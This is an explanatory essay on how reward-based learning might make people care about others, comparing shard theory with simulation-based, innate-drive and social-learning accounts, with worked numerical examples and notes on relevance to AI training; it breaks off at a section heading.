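# How reinforcement could teach people to care about others: shard theory's account, its rivals and its use for AI training

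## Reinforcement, credit assignment and what counts as caring

Shard theory is an account of how people come to have their values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set it out in 2022, when Turner was a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In their view, people start life with crude inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar when hungry, rather than a desire for friendship or justice. These rewards strengthen whatever thinking led to them, until something like a value has formed. Altruism is hard for this theory to explain, because sugar rewards the person who eats it, yet a learner built this way must somehow end up wanting somebody else to be well. Other researchers explain altruism differently. The question also matters to AI developers, who use rewards to train their systems and would like those systems to care about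 people.

A two-year-old sees her playmate crying and brings him a toy. Her behavior has several possible explanations. An adult may have once praised her for something similar. Crying may upset her, and she may have learned that a toy makes it stop. Her mother may have soothed her with a toy last week, and the boy's face reminds her of that. Or she may have been born with the wish to comfort others.

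Children do behave like this, though less reliably than the story suggests. *From action to ethics*, a paper on how children become helpful, describes a girl of two and a half who saw her mother lying unwell on the couch, promised to help her feel better and fetched her a toy. Bulgarelli and Jones (2023), in *The typical and atypical development of empathy*, report that children responded less warmly during 21 hours in a North London nursery. When a classmate cried, the two-to-three-year-olds mostly carried on with what they were doing (about 60% of reactions) or cried as well. The three-to-four-year-olds tended to stare. Only one child hugged a crying classmate, and he was following his teacher's example. This is only one nursery, but an account of how children come to care has to fit both the indifference and the helping.

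### Reward, prediction error and credit

Reinforcement learning is learning from the consequences of one's actions. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace the idea to Edward Thorndike, who watched cats escape from puzzle boxes by trial and error. He concluded that an action becomes more likely if its outcome is pleasant and less likely if it is unpleasant. Around the same time, Ivan Pavlov showed that an animal will respond to a neutral cue, such as a sound, once the cue has regularly come before food.

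For a while it looked as though closeness in time was all that mattered. Leon Kamin's experiments with rats ruled this out. Kamin trained the animals until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing new about the second cue, because the outcome no longer surprised them. What drives learning is the prediction error, the gap between the reward that arrives and the reward the learner expected. The simplest formula for this is the delta rule:

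change in weight = learning rate × prediction error × feature

A feature is a number for how strongly something is present, such as 1 when a bell is ringing and 0 when it is not. Its weight is how much reward the learner expects because of it, and the learner's total expectation is the sum of each weight times its feature. The learning rate controls how much the weights change in response to an error. With a learning rate of 0.1, a bell that comes before food worth 1 goes from a weight of 0 to 0.1 after the first meal, to 0.19 after the second, and so on towards 1. This rule produces Kamin's result because once the bell's weight has reached 1, the error is zero, and the weight of a light added next to the bell stays at 0. If the food stops coming, the error turns negative and the bell's weight starts to fall. The influential model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 is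 essentially this rule, with extra terms for how noticeable the cue and the outcome are.

Rescorla and Wagner's model treats each trial as a single lump. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to events unfolding in time, and their method, temporal-difference learning, became a cornerstone of machine learning. Its prediction error, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* writes it, is

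δ = r(t) + V(t+1) − V(t)

where r(t) is the reward arriving now, V(t+1) the reward expected from here on, and V(t) what the learner expected a moment ago. (Most versions also shrink the future term a little, so that later rewards count for less.) Suppose the bell has gained value and now rings without warning. Expectation jumps, so δ is positive before any food has appeared, and whatever the animal did just before the bell gets stronger. The bell has become a learned reinforcer: a cue that reinforces behaviour because it used to predict something else. The food, or more exactly the signal that inborn circuitry produces when a hungry animal eats it, is a primary reward. For the child with the toy this distinction matters a great deal. A smile might reinforce her behaviour only because smiling people have fed and held her, or it might do so because human brains come built to find smiles rewarding.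 The two are hard to tell apart by watching her.

There is good evidence that brains compute something of this kind. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described recordings from monkeys in which 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons tested fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change when a fully expected reward arrived. Later experimenters activated dopamine neurons in rats with light and found that the animals learned about a cue when blocking would otherwise have prevented it. More recent findings complicate this account. Dopamine neurons can respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, and they contribute to learning that involves no reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field is probably moving towards a new paradigm. The finding that rewards strengthen behaviour is much older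 than the work on dopamine and is not in question, but the dispute is a reason not to infer human values directly from a temporal-difference equation.

A reward usually comes at the end of a long stream of perceptions, thoughts and acts. Credit assignment determines which of them the reward strengthens. The delta rule does this roughly, because its last term limits weight changes to features active at the time. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary of Pope and Turner's work, gives a social example. A person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

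In the toy example, suppose the girl finds it rewarding when the boy stops crying. His sad face, the toy, the awful noise and a teacher looking on were all active in her mind just before. If most of the credit goes to the teacher's gaze, she is learning to perform for teachers, but if it goes to the thought of the boy feeling better, she is learning something much closer to care. A good part of the disagreement about altruism is over which of these outcomes the brain's learning rules, or its inborn circuits, tend to favour.

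Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain for AI safety, uses credit assignment to define wanting. In *Social drives 1*, he defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself. He adds that the learner soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

### What prediction teaches without reward

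Not all learning needs a reward. Edward Tolman and others showed that animals that had only explored a place, or had encountered two neutral stimuli together, could later use what they had learned. This knowledge was part of a world model, the learned machinery an agent uses to represent and predict its surroundings.

Prediction alone can build such a model. The learner guesses what it will see or hear next, compares the guess with what happens, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. This update resembles the delta rule, but its target is the next sensation instead of a reward, so the learner can learn from every waking moment. Large language models get most of their knowledge in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of text. A toddler who learned this way would find out that dropped cups fall, that a crumpling face comes before crying, and that a toy often stops the crying.

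The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge relies on this picture in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He suggests that much of the cortex starts out unstructured and learns by prediction, and that the reward signals reaching it are very sparse by comparison. An animal cannot try every situation to see how rewarding it is, so it needs a reward model. This is a learned function that predicts how rewarding a situation will be from the world model's representation of it, even if the animal has only imagined the situation.

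People are much easier to predict when treated as creatures with beliefs and feelings. A capable world model should therefore come to represent other people's minds, whether or not the person or system using it cares about them. Millidge gives the example of an ideal planner that simulates a person perfectly in order to exploit them. Similarly, the two-year-old could know that the boy is sad and that a toy would cheer him up, without wanting him to feel better.

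### Catching a feeling, understanding it and minding about it

"Empathy" covers several things that can occur separately. The handbook chapter *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* (2025) starts with emotional contagion, in which one individual catches another's state, as when one baby's crying sets off the next. Contagion does not require knowing whose feeling it is. Empathic simulation goes further, because a person represents another's state using the same processes that handle her own. Even people who are good at this, as bullies can be, may not wish to help.

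Empathic concern is a feeling for another person that includes wanting them to be better off. *The emergence of human prosociality* distinguishes knowing how someone feels from caring how they feel. Helping is behaviour, which may result from concern or from many other causes.

Emotional contagion shows how loose these links are, because an onlooker who catches another's distress may help, leave, or help only for her own comfort. Rats will free a cage mate from a restrainer, but a drug that reduces anxiety stops them doing it, which suggests that some shared distress is necessary. But a distressed rat might be trying to rescue its companion or to calm itself, and *The Benefits and Costs of Empathy in Moral Decision Making* describes the two as difficult to distinguish.

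### Altruism in the mind and in biology

Philosophers usually define psychological altruism by what a person ultimately wants. A psychological altruist has an ultimate desire for another person's well-being, meaning a desire that does not depend on a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives the example of someone who wants an espresso, believes the best one is on Main Street, and so wants to go there. The desire to go to Main Street is instrumental, since it exists only because of the desire for espresso and that belief. Similarly, someone who visits a rich aunt and wants her to be comfortable only as a means to an inheritance is helping for gain.

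Biologists call an organism's behavior altruistic if it lowers the organism's own fitness (roughly, the number of descendants it can expect) while raising another's. Neither this sense nor the psychological one implies the other. Cells in a body benefit other cells at their own expense without wanting anything. A parent who loves a child for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, but helping one's own offspring usually raises one's fitness, so biologists would not normally call it altruism. Evolutionary arguments that natural selection must favor selfishness therefore do not show what the girl with the toy wants.

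A harder question is whether concern counts as altruism if the learner has it only because it was rewarded. *The Ways of Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018) separates what a desire is for from how it came about. It calls a desire for another's good as an end "nonclassical" altruism if reward taught it, and "classical" altruism if it has another origin, chiefly an inborn disposition to help. Both count as altruism on the standard definition, which concerns what a person wants now and not how she came to want it. That seems right, since someone who learned to love music because her lessons came with biscuits still loves music.

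Piccinini and Schulz also point out a difficulty for any account built on reward. Reward can make a desire recur only after it has occurred once, so something other than reward must have produced the first occurrence. It could be an inborn disposition or a by-product of some other process, and the accounts of altruism differ on what that source is.

### One act, several motives

There are at least four possible explanations for why the girl offers the toy. She may want the boy to feel better, want her own distress to end, or want praise. Or she may want nothing in particular and act out of a habit that earlier rewards built up. Researchers have to change the circumstances to tell these explanations apart.

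| What moves her | Nobody will know | Helping is costly and leaving is easy | Praise and treats stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| His feeling better | Helps | Often helps | Helps |
| Her own relief | Helps | Leaves | Helps if that is the easiest way to get relief |
| Praise | Does not help | Helps only if the praise is worth it | Stops once she notices |
| Habit | Helps | May help anyway | Helps for a time |

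The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues spent decades running such tests on adults. In one, students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year hoping for a friend. The experimenters asked some readers to imagine how Janet felt and others to focus objectively on her writing. They also used sealed envelopes to assure some students that neither Janet nor the experimenters would ever learn if they turned her down. Students who had imagined her feelings offered her more of their time whether or not anyone would know, which fear of what others would think cannot explain.

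In another experiment, students watched an actress, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks, and were then offered the chance to take her place. If they refused, some would have to watch eight more rounds, while the rest could go home. Students who had been led to see Elaine as similar to themselves tended to volunteer even when they could leave, though someone seeking only their own relief should have left. The effect disappeared in a later version in which the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful. Students in that version could still have cared about Elaine for her own sake, but not as much as they cared about avoiding pain.

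Critics replied that the sympathetic students may have helped because they expected Elaine's distress to keep troubling them at home. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 and found that people who felt empathy still helped when they believed they would easily put the victim out of their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Batson's case as strong but unfinished. For instance, a person may help because she believes God sees even a decision hidden in an envelope, or because she wants to comply with a norm, which is neither selfishness nor concern for the person in need. Batson's experiments also don't show where concern for others comes from. They examine what adults want at the moment of helping, and an adult who wants Janet to be happy could have learned to want that or could have been disposed to it from birth.

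Watching what happens after rewards stop gives more direct evidence of the learning history. A child who helps for praise should stop helping when the praise stops, and in one study of toddlers, outside rewards even seemed to weaken the inclination to help. Continued helping is harder to interpret, because habits persist too. Habit depends on what was rewarded in the past, not on what the present situation calls for, so a better test is to make the usual act useless. If the boy pushes the toy away, a girl acting from habit will hold it out again or wander off, while a girl who wants him to feel better has a reason to try something else.

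There are four competing accounts of how she might become that second girl. In shard theory, ordinary rewards and credit assignment build learned influences on her decisions, called shards, and some of these come to steer her toward other people's welfare. Millidge treats care as a side effect of simulation. The girl represents the boy's distress much as she represents her own, so a reward model trained on her own experiences also responds to his. Byrnes argues, most recently in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), that compassion depends on inborn social drives, which are circuits that produce reward for something about other people. In the fourth account, she learns to help mainly through other people's thanks, praise and disapproval, and eventually keeps helping without them.

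## The shard theory account of how a child comes to care

Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner published their main essay in September 2022. In it they explain how a baby comes to want juice, then use the same steps to explain why adults care about children, and most about a child they can see.

### What a baby's brain starts with

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, starts out locally random, meaning that genes set its overall layout but not the fine wiring that will later hold the idea of a dog or a promise. In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Pope said that genes specify some circuits exactly, such as those that keep the heart beating and probably the reflex that pulls a hand away from something painful. They specify very little of what the prefrontal cortex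 will do. Infants also seem to look at faces more than at other things. This habit affects what an infant learns about, although it is not a reward.

The account also assumes that the brain learns by making predictions. According to Pope, it makes many at once, from what the eyes will see in the next second to whether the body is about to fall ill. Through this learning, a child acquires the concepts that her later values are about. For example, a toddler cannot want her playmate to feel better until she has some idea of what feeling better is.

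Finally, Pope and Turner assume that the brain does reinforcement learning, driven by inborn circuits that respond only to simple signals. The work on dopamine roughly supports this. The assumption that the cortex starts out random is harder to establish. Pope relies partly on Byrnes, who has argued for a similar picture, and partly on similarities between brains and artificial networks. For instance, researchers have used a language model's activity on a text to predict activity in the language areas of people taking in the same text. In some studies the prediction was about as good as the noise in the recordings allowed. But these results concern language, so they are weak evidence about how the wish to comfort someone forms.

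### What genes can point to

Turner argued in July 2022 that genes are very unlikely to have built a circuit that produces reward whenever a person thinks of someone else being better off, even if caring for others helped our ancestors to survive. Turner's reason was that genes have no way to locate that thought.

Turner thinks the genome faces the same problem as developers who want an AI system to value trees. The developers can expect the network to learn a concept of a tree during training, but they cannot predict which connections will hold it, so they cannot write a program in advance that finds the concept and counts the trees. Similarly, if the cortex starts out random, learning determines where the idea of another person's welfare ends up, and the location differs from person to person. For the same reason, he doubts that any inborn circuit detects that someone is thinking about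 their family, cheating on a partner or facing a person of higher status.

Sensory cells, by contrast, are in predictable places, so genes could connect a crude detector for cute faces to the retina and have it trigger reward. This is why the account starts from tastes and faces.

One reply is that the idea of a person may form in roughly the same place in everyone, relative to other ideas, so genes could aim a circuit at that place. Turner answers that people born blind also care about others, even though their brains develop a very different arrangement of functions and a circuit aimed at the usual place would miss.

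A better reply is that genes don't have to specify a concept's address if they can build a circuit that learns to find the concept. Rats seem to have such a circuit for salt. Experimenters sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats ran from the sprayer. When the experimenters then injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight back to the sprayer. Salt water had never rewarded these rats, so simple reinforcement cannot explain their behavior. Pope, following Byrnes, told Filan that the likely explanation is an inborn circuit that learns to predict salt water in the mouth. Learning to do this links the circuit to whatever the rat has learned about where salt water comes from. When the body runs short of salt, this link, which Pope calls a learned pointer, makes the sprayer attractive.

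Something similar might work for feelings. Pope thinks genes could build circuits that respond to the overall pattern of brain activity during anger or awe, wherever the brain stores the related ideas. Turner has also become less sure of his argument. He put the chance that the genome has access to several interesting kinds of thought at 3% in August 2022, then raised it to 30% in October 2024 after the discovery of gradient routing, a training method that gives rough control over which part of an artificial network learns what.

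So the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that genes probably cannot reward kind thoughts directly and have to work through cruder signals that tend to accompany them. Pope and Turner can accept this, but so can Byrnes, who thinks inborn circuits for social reward are much more elaborate than a detector for cute faces.

The argument also allows for substantial genetic differences between people. *The heritability of human values* (2022) criticises shard theory from the standpoint of behaviour genetics, and twin studies do find that genes influence many traits. Pope starts by guessing that genes and environment matter about equally for any trait, and he expects genes to act mainly by setting what people find rewarding. For example, no gene encodes the concept of ice cream, but a person whose reward circuits respond strongly to sugar will probably grow up with a sweet tooth.

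### From the taste of juice to wanting juice

Suppose a hungry baby gets hold of a pouch of apple juice, brings it to her mouth and sips. The sugar triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens what she had just been doing. After a few such accidents, she reaches almost by reflex for a pouch in the middle of her view. She can't go after juice that is behind her, because her brain does not yet represent it.

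As her world model improves, she begins to represent things that are out of sight. One day she happens to turn round while the pouch is behind her. Seeing it triggers the old reflex, and she gets her sip. The reward also makes her more likely to turn round when she believes the juice is behind her. With repetition, more and more of what she knows becomes linked to getting juice. Eventually she can predict what her movements will lead to, and she picks the ones that get her juice.

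Pope and Turner call the result a juice-shard. A shard is a set of learned influences on decisions that certain contexts activate and that similar past rewards have strengthened. The juice-shard includes "reach for the pouch in front of me" and "turn round if the pouch is behind me". Pope and Turner expect shards to share one world model, rather than each being a separate mind with its own view of the world. Several shards can be active at once and push the baby towards different plans. If she kept turning from the juice to a friendly adult and back, she would get neither, so she learns to settle on one plan.

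According to Pope and Turner, the baby comes to want juice rather than reward because of what was active in her mind before the reward arrived. The thought that made her turn round was about juice. She does not know that her brain contains a reward circuit, so the thought of setting it off played no part in her decision, and credit assignment could not strengthen it. Pope compares reward to a chisel that shapes a person's values.

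Adults do know about reward, but most still do not pursue it for its own sake. *Shard Theory*, a 2022 overview from the same research group, gives the example of heroin, which many people avoid even though they know how strongly it would reward them. They can foresee that taking it would strengthen their wish for more until they neglected everything else they value. This fits the account, though people may also avoid heroin simply because they fear illness or prison.

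### From a smile to caring about a child

Pope and Turner explain care by replacing the sugar detector with a smile detector. They suggest that a crude inborn circuit outside the cortex may produce reward when someone smiles, and that an inborn tendency may draw attention to anything with relatively large eyes, including children. Suppose an adult at a fair helps a lost child find her parents. The child smiles, the circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens the decision to help.

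The circuit responds only to how a face looks, but the adult's world model can represent the child's happiness. Making children happy and keeping them safe are both reliable ways to get smiles. Pope and Turner conclude that people probably develop a shard for children, with some parts concerned with the children's happiness and others with their safety.

The two-year-old with the toy could learn in the same way from the boy's smile, as long as she was thinking of cheering him up when she gave it to him.

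The example explains concern for a child's happiness better than concern for the child's safety. A lost child smiles when she sees her father, but a toddler usually screams when an adult takes scissors away or pulls him back from the road. If smiles were the only reward, adults would learn to let him keep the scissors. To explain why they don't, Pope and Turner have to assume other rewards, or an adult who already wants the child to be happy and can foresee that the scissors could hurt him.

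Another reason smiles cannot be the only source of care is that people born blind never see them. Pope told Filan that blind people hardly differ from sighted people in their morals, which he takes as a sign that human values form reliably even when people's experience is very different. If rewards taught a person born blind to care, those rewards must have depended on something else, perhaps laughter, a tone of voice or touch.

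### How the credit falls

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what this kind of learning does and does not settle. Let the girl's chance of helping be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

Here x is a list of features, w is the list of their weights, and w·x is the sum of each weight times its feature. This formula, the logistic function, turns any sum into a probability. A sum of zero gives 0.5, and larger sums bring the probability closer to 1. There are two features, "child visible" and "child will be happy", and each is 1 if it is present in her thinking and 0 if not. When she helps and a reward follows, the weights change by

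change in weights = learning rate × reward × (1 − p) × x

This is a standard rule for making a rewarded action more likely. It resembles the delta rule, with 1 − p in place of the prediction error, so rewarding an action that was already likely changes the weights only a little. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, the change is (1 − p)·x.

Both weights start at zero. The first time she helps, both features are present and p is 0.5, so each weight rises by 0.5. The second time, the weights sum to 1 and p is 0.73, so each weight rises by another 0.27.

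| Rewarded acts of helping so far | Weight of each feature | Chance of helping a child in view | Chance of helping a distant child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The distant child gets less help because only "child will be happy" is present when she thinks of him.

A third feature could be "my reward will fire". The girl never had this thought, so the feature's value was 0 on both occasions. The update to a feature's weight is multiplied by the feature's value, so this weight does not change. This is a numerical version of Pope and Turner's point about the juice.

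The result depends on when she first thinks of her own reward. Suppose that by her third act of helping she has noticed that helping feels good, and thinks of this as she decides. All three features now get credit, but her chance of helping is already 0.82, so each weight rises by only 0.18. The weight for her own reward is then 0.18, against 0.95 for the boy's happiness. As with Kamin's rats, earlier learning limits how much weight a new feature can gain. If she had been thinking of her own reward from the start, it would have gained as much weight as his happiness. So the argument that people come to value things other than reward assumes that they learn about those things first. That is plausible for a baby learning to value juice, but less so for a six-year-old who knows that her teacher gives out stickers.

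"Child visible" and "child will be happy" are harder to separate, because both were present whenever the reward came and so got exactly the same credit. After two acts, the girl has a 0.68 chance of pressing a toy on a visible child who does not want it, and the same chance of helping a distant child who would be delighted. Anything else that was regularly on her mind at those moments would also get the same credit, such as the expectation that the boy would smile or that the teacher would be pleased. A person who wanted smiles would behave much like a person who wanted happiness, except towards a child who was too ill to smile.

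*Shard Theory* accepts this and treats it as normal. As an example of how crude the brain's rule could be, it suggests that a reward may strengthen every process that was running in the last 30 seconds but not just before then. Such a rule would strengthen a random twitch of the arm along with the decision to offer the toy. Repetition removes the twitch, because twitches do not reliably come before reward, but it keeps whatever does. A learner of this kind ends up with many values, one for each thing it can represent that helps to predict reward. On this view, concern about others' happiness can fairly easily become one of a child's many values.

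Having the right concept does not guarantee that reward attaches to it. Pope gave Filan an example from research on language models. Models trained on large amounts of text represent well whether one sentence follows from another. When researchers trained such models further to judge this, some relied on how many words the sentences shared. This shortcut gave perfect scores in training but failed on new kinds of examples. Whether a model used the real concept or the shortcut depended on the examples in the extra training.

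The girl, too, needs experiences in which one feature is present without the other. Suppose that, after her first two acts of helping, she makes a card for a boy who is ill at home, and he smiles when she brings it. He was out of view when she decided to make it, so only "child will be happy" gets credit. Its weight rises from 0.77 to 1.09, and her chance of helping a distant child rises from 0.68 to 0.75. Such occasions will be rare if her reward comes from a smile detector, because she has to see the child's face to be rewarded, and most of the children whose faces she sees were already in front of her when she decided to help.

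Genes can enter the same calculation through the size of the reward. If a smile is worth 2 to another child, her chance of helping after the same two acts is 0.92 for a child in view and 0.78 for a distant one.

### The drowning child

The philosopher Peter Singer asks people to imagine passing a pond in which a small child is drowning. Most would wade in even if it ruined an expensive pair of shoes, but few of them send the price of those shoes to save a child in another country.

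Pope and Turner think we should expect this if past rewards built the concern. People mostly received those rewards face to face, so the sight of a child in trouble activates the relevant shard strongly. Knowing that such a child exists activates it less, and the thought that people are suffering somewhere activates it even less. CHAI's summary similarly describes a "friendship-shard" that influences a person when the friend is nearby. Turner has noticed that he is more inclined to make plans with his friends when he is already with them.

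Pope and Turner explain insensitivity to numbers in the same way. People will usually pay more to save many lives than to save one, but nowhere near proportionally more. Pope and Turner attribute this to people having learned to help mostly by dealing with one person at a time, rather than to bad arithmetic. Nothing in those encounters would make the urge to help a thousand times stronger for a thousand children. In the worked example, "child will be happy" has a value of 1 regardless of the number of children.

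These explanations are reasonable, but they do little to distinguish shard theory from its rivals. It is also easier to imagine being in a child's place when the child is in view, and an inborn drive triggered by faces or cries would respond more strongly at the pond than to a charity's letter. The facts mainly count against the idea that people simply value welfare wherever it occurs.

The emphasis on context also explains why people try to manage their own future wishes. Someone who wants to stay fit may keep Oreos out of sight. This makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates a desire that is otherwise inactive. Pope pointed out to Filan that it would make no sense for a person who gave Oreos and fitness fixed values and weighed them against each other. Care for distant people could work similarly. Someone who knows that she cares more about them when watching the news than when reading her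 bank statement might set up a monthly donation right after the news.

### Predictions and hindsight

Pope and Turner knew all these facts about altruism before they had the theory, and a flexible enough theory can explain any fact. To show that theirs is not that flexible, they imagine someone claiming that people become timid near very tall sunflowers. A shard theorist would look for past rewards or punishments that could have taught people this. There are almost none, so the theory correctly predicts that people are not timid near sunflowers.

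This shows that the theory rules something out, but the test is easy. Everyone knew the answer in advance, and a determined theorist could have invented a history to explain a different one. For example, the theorist could have said that sunflowers grow in quiet places, which may reward quiet behaviour. Such stories are hard to check because nobody has a record of all the rewards in a person's life. Pope conceded much of this when Filan asked for falsifiable predictions. He called the sunflower case "a retrodiction instead of a prediction" and said that most of the theory's successes concern things people already knew about human beings. He also said that predictions are difficult because people differ so much.

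He also said that the theory must allow for evil, because some people are evil. This is fair, but it means that shard theory does not by itself predict that people will care about each other. That prediction requires adding particular rewards and a particular upbringing. The smile detector is one such addition, and it is easier to test than shard theory itself. If smiles are a primary reward, infants should find them rewarding before they could have learned that smiling people bring milk. Children should also be most ready to help in situations like those where helping has earned them smiles.

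The theory does not explain well why people get better at assigning credit as they grow older. A man may realise years later that a joke of his humiliated a friend, and stop making such jokes, though nothing has punished him in the meantime. Crude reward circuits have no access to that kind of understanding. *Shard Theory* suggests that shards may influence which thoughts get strengthened, but says that this is not a good explanation and that such puzzles might turn out to refute the theory. It also estimates, as a first guess, that the whole attempt is more likely to fail than to succeed. The puzzle matters for altruism because remorse over an old unkindness seems to be one way people become kinder.

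Another complaint is that the theory is not new. One early critic thought most of its claims were true, but that nearly all the true ones were already in the literature on predictive processing or on minds made up of several agents. The critic found the new claims, including the one about the genome, somewhat confused, and thought the new vocabulary made the older research harder to find. Pope himself describes Byrnes's work as closely related. This overlap does not make shard theory false. Evidence for the shared ideas, such as reinforcement learning or prediction in the brain, would support it, but would not support it in particular. Its account of altruism is distinctive in claiming that very crude rewards are enough.

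### What the account leaves out

Pope and Turner say their 2022 story is simplified. They leave several topics for later, including learned reinforcers, moral reflection and imitation, all of which matter for altruism.

The juice story uses only inborn rewards, but in the interview Pope added learned reinforcers. If smiles are among them, a child could learn to care about making people smile without an inborn smile detector, and thanks and praise could become rewarding too.

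Moral reflection came up because Filan is a vegan. Pope had suggested that abstract principles rarely affect what people choose to eat, and Filan replied that his own do, since he turns down meat although he does not think it tastes bad. Smiles could not have rewarded his concern for animals such as fish. Pope answered that people tend to learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs, which can lead them to extend their concern to creatures that look nothing like them. *Shard Theory* offers a different explanation, in which a person's shards converge on a common rule that serves each shard's goals in the situations that affect them. The rule then also applies in situations that affect none of those goals. Either process could extend concern far beyond the people whose smiles first rewarded it. But neither follows from the account of smiles as rewards, and a preference for consistency could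 equally lead someone to care less about the child in the pond.

Imitation matters because, as Piccinini and Schulz pointed out, something other than reward has to produce the first desire to help. The girl in the worked example started with an even chance of helping only because all the weights were zero. A real toddler could do hundreds of other things when a classmate cries, and the one boy in the London nursery who gave a hug was copying his teacher. Copying could produce the first act of helping, but the child may not have the right thought while she helps. If she is thinking only about the teacher, the thought of the crying boy feeling better gets no credit, even if he smiles.

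## Care as a side effect of simulating other people

A girl who copies her teacher's hug may be thinking only of the teacher. But if the sight of a crying boy upset her by itself, she would be thinking about his distress before anyone taught her to help. Millidge argues that brains like ours produce this effect without a dedicated mechanism. Pope and Turner's 2022 essay does not rely on this idea. In CHAI's example of the friend's smile, reward strengthens the decision to tell a joke whether or not the joker feels any of the friend's amusement. The two accounts can still work together, and Millidge's could supply some of what shard theory leaves out.

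### From my pain to hers

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that the basic form of empathy can arise without having evolved as a special ability. Rewards are few and possible situations are many, so a learnt reward model has to judge most situations by the familiar ones they resemble. This account differs from the view, often held by researchers, that empathy is a special ability that evolved because animals that helped others got help in return.

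The world model determines which experiences have similar representations. An efficient one represents pain once and adds a marker for whose pain it is. Millidge estimates that keeping entirely separate versions of pain and every other concept for oneself and for others would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. "I am hurt" and "she is hurt" therefore end up with similar representations. If the reward model is smooth, meaning that it gives similar values to similar representations, some of the badness of a child's own pain will extend to another child's. This is spillover, the extension of value learned for one's own experiences to similar experiences of others. (Self-other overlap, a training method for AI models, starts from a similar idea.) But spillover is an error in predicting reward, and Byrnes objects in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the child would soon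 unlearn it.

The argument fits in one line:

V = w(shared) · shared features + w(self) · self features

V is the reward the model predicts for a situation. The shared features describe what is happening, whoever it happens to, such as "someone has fallen and is hurt". The self features are present only when it happens to the child herself, such as the sting in her own knee. Each w is a weight she has learned from her own rewards. When another child falls, the self features are 0, so V depends only on the shared features.

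Suppose there is one feature of each kind, both are 1 when the girl falls, and each fall is worth −1. Both weights start at 0. The delta rule changes them by the same amount after every fall, and they settle at −0.5 each. The model then predicts −1 for her own fall and −0.5 for another child's, though nothing that happened to another child has ever rewarded or punished her.

The size of the spillover depends on what the self feature is. Suppose it is just a marker for "this is happening to me", present when she drinks juice, worth +1, as well as when she falls. If she does both equally often, the two cancel out and the marker's weight stays near 0. "Hurt" then gets a weight near −1, and another child's fall seems as bad as her own. Millidge's argument gives a reason to expect some spillover, but the amount depends on details of the world model that nobody knows.

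Shared features can also activate to different degrees. With a weight of −0.5, a classmate's fall that activates the feature at 0.8 has a value of −0.4, while a fish's injury that activates it at 0.1 has a value of −0.05. Millidge therefore predicts that empathy is stronger towards those more like oneself. He cites studies in which people empathised more with members of their own group and with species closely related to humans.

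Another learning account predicts much the same pattern. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that people catch other people's feelings by learning to associate how an emotion feels with how it looks or sounds. A crying baby hears crying while she is distressed. She cannot see her own face, but she sees her caregivers copy its expressions. In one study, infants and caregivers matched each other's behaviour about once a minute when face to face, and in 79% of cases the caregiver was imitating the infant. On this view, an animal responds most to familiar companions because it has most often felt the same things at the same time as they did.

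Rats and mice freeze at the sight of another animal receiving electric shocks only if they have received shocks themselves, which supports the idea that the animal's own experience comes first. Millidge's account also predicts this, since an animal that has never been hurt has no learned value to spill over. But freezing doesn't show that the animal is concerned for the other. In another experiment, rats gave up food if pulling the lever for it shocked another rat. That is closer to the concern Millidge needs to explain, although those rats may simply have disliked the squealing.

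According to Millidge, the wish to help comes from the reward model, while wincing at another's pain comes from a separate learned system, centred on the amygdala, that predicts bodily reactions such as flinching. When this system wrongly treats another's pain as a sign of pain to come, the body reacts as if it were about to be hurt.

This difference affects whether the result is altruism. A girl who is only wincing can get relief by leaving the room. But if her reward model gives a low value to the boy being hurt, a plan that leaves him hurt still looks bad to her after she has gone, as long as she is thinking about him.

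### Widening and narrowing the effect

Most people mind a rival's pain much less than their own, and some enjoy it. Millidge explains this by proposing that evolution has strengthened the basic effect in some cases and weakened it in others. The hormone oxytocin, which is involved in parental care, strengthens empathic responses. Humans, chimpanzees and rodents respond more to individuals they are close to and less to rivals.

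Millidge supports this with a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups initially responded to suffering on either side, but their response to the other side then weakened while their response to their own side grew. Millidge infers that the early response is automatic and the later suppression is learned, because genes cannot specify in advance who the enemy will be. He thinks this is also why mass killings usually follow a long campaign to dehumanise the victims.

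The timing fits his account, but it does not show where the early response came from. These adolescents had already had years of social learning, and an inborn response to suffering could have appeared just as early. The adjustments also make the account harder to test, because it can attribute feeling for a stranger to spillover and a lack of feeling to suppression.

Psychopathy is a better test. If empathy comes from the ordinary reward model, people with very little empathy should also have trouble learning from their own rewards and punishments. Millidge reports that psychopaths do have this trouble, especially with punishments, along with blunted emotions and poor self-control. Finding a group of people who learned normally from their own pain but were indifferent to everyone else's would be evidence against his view.

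### The cheapest way to predict a person

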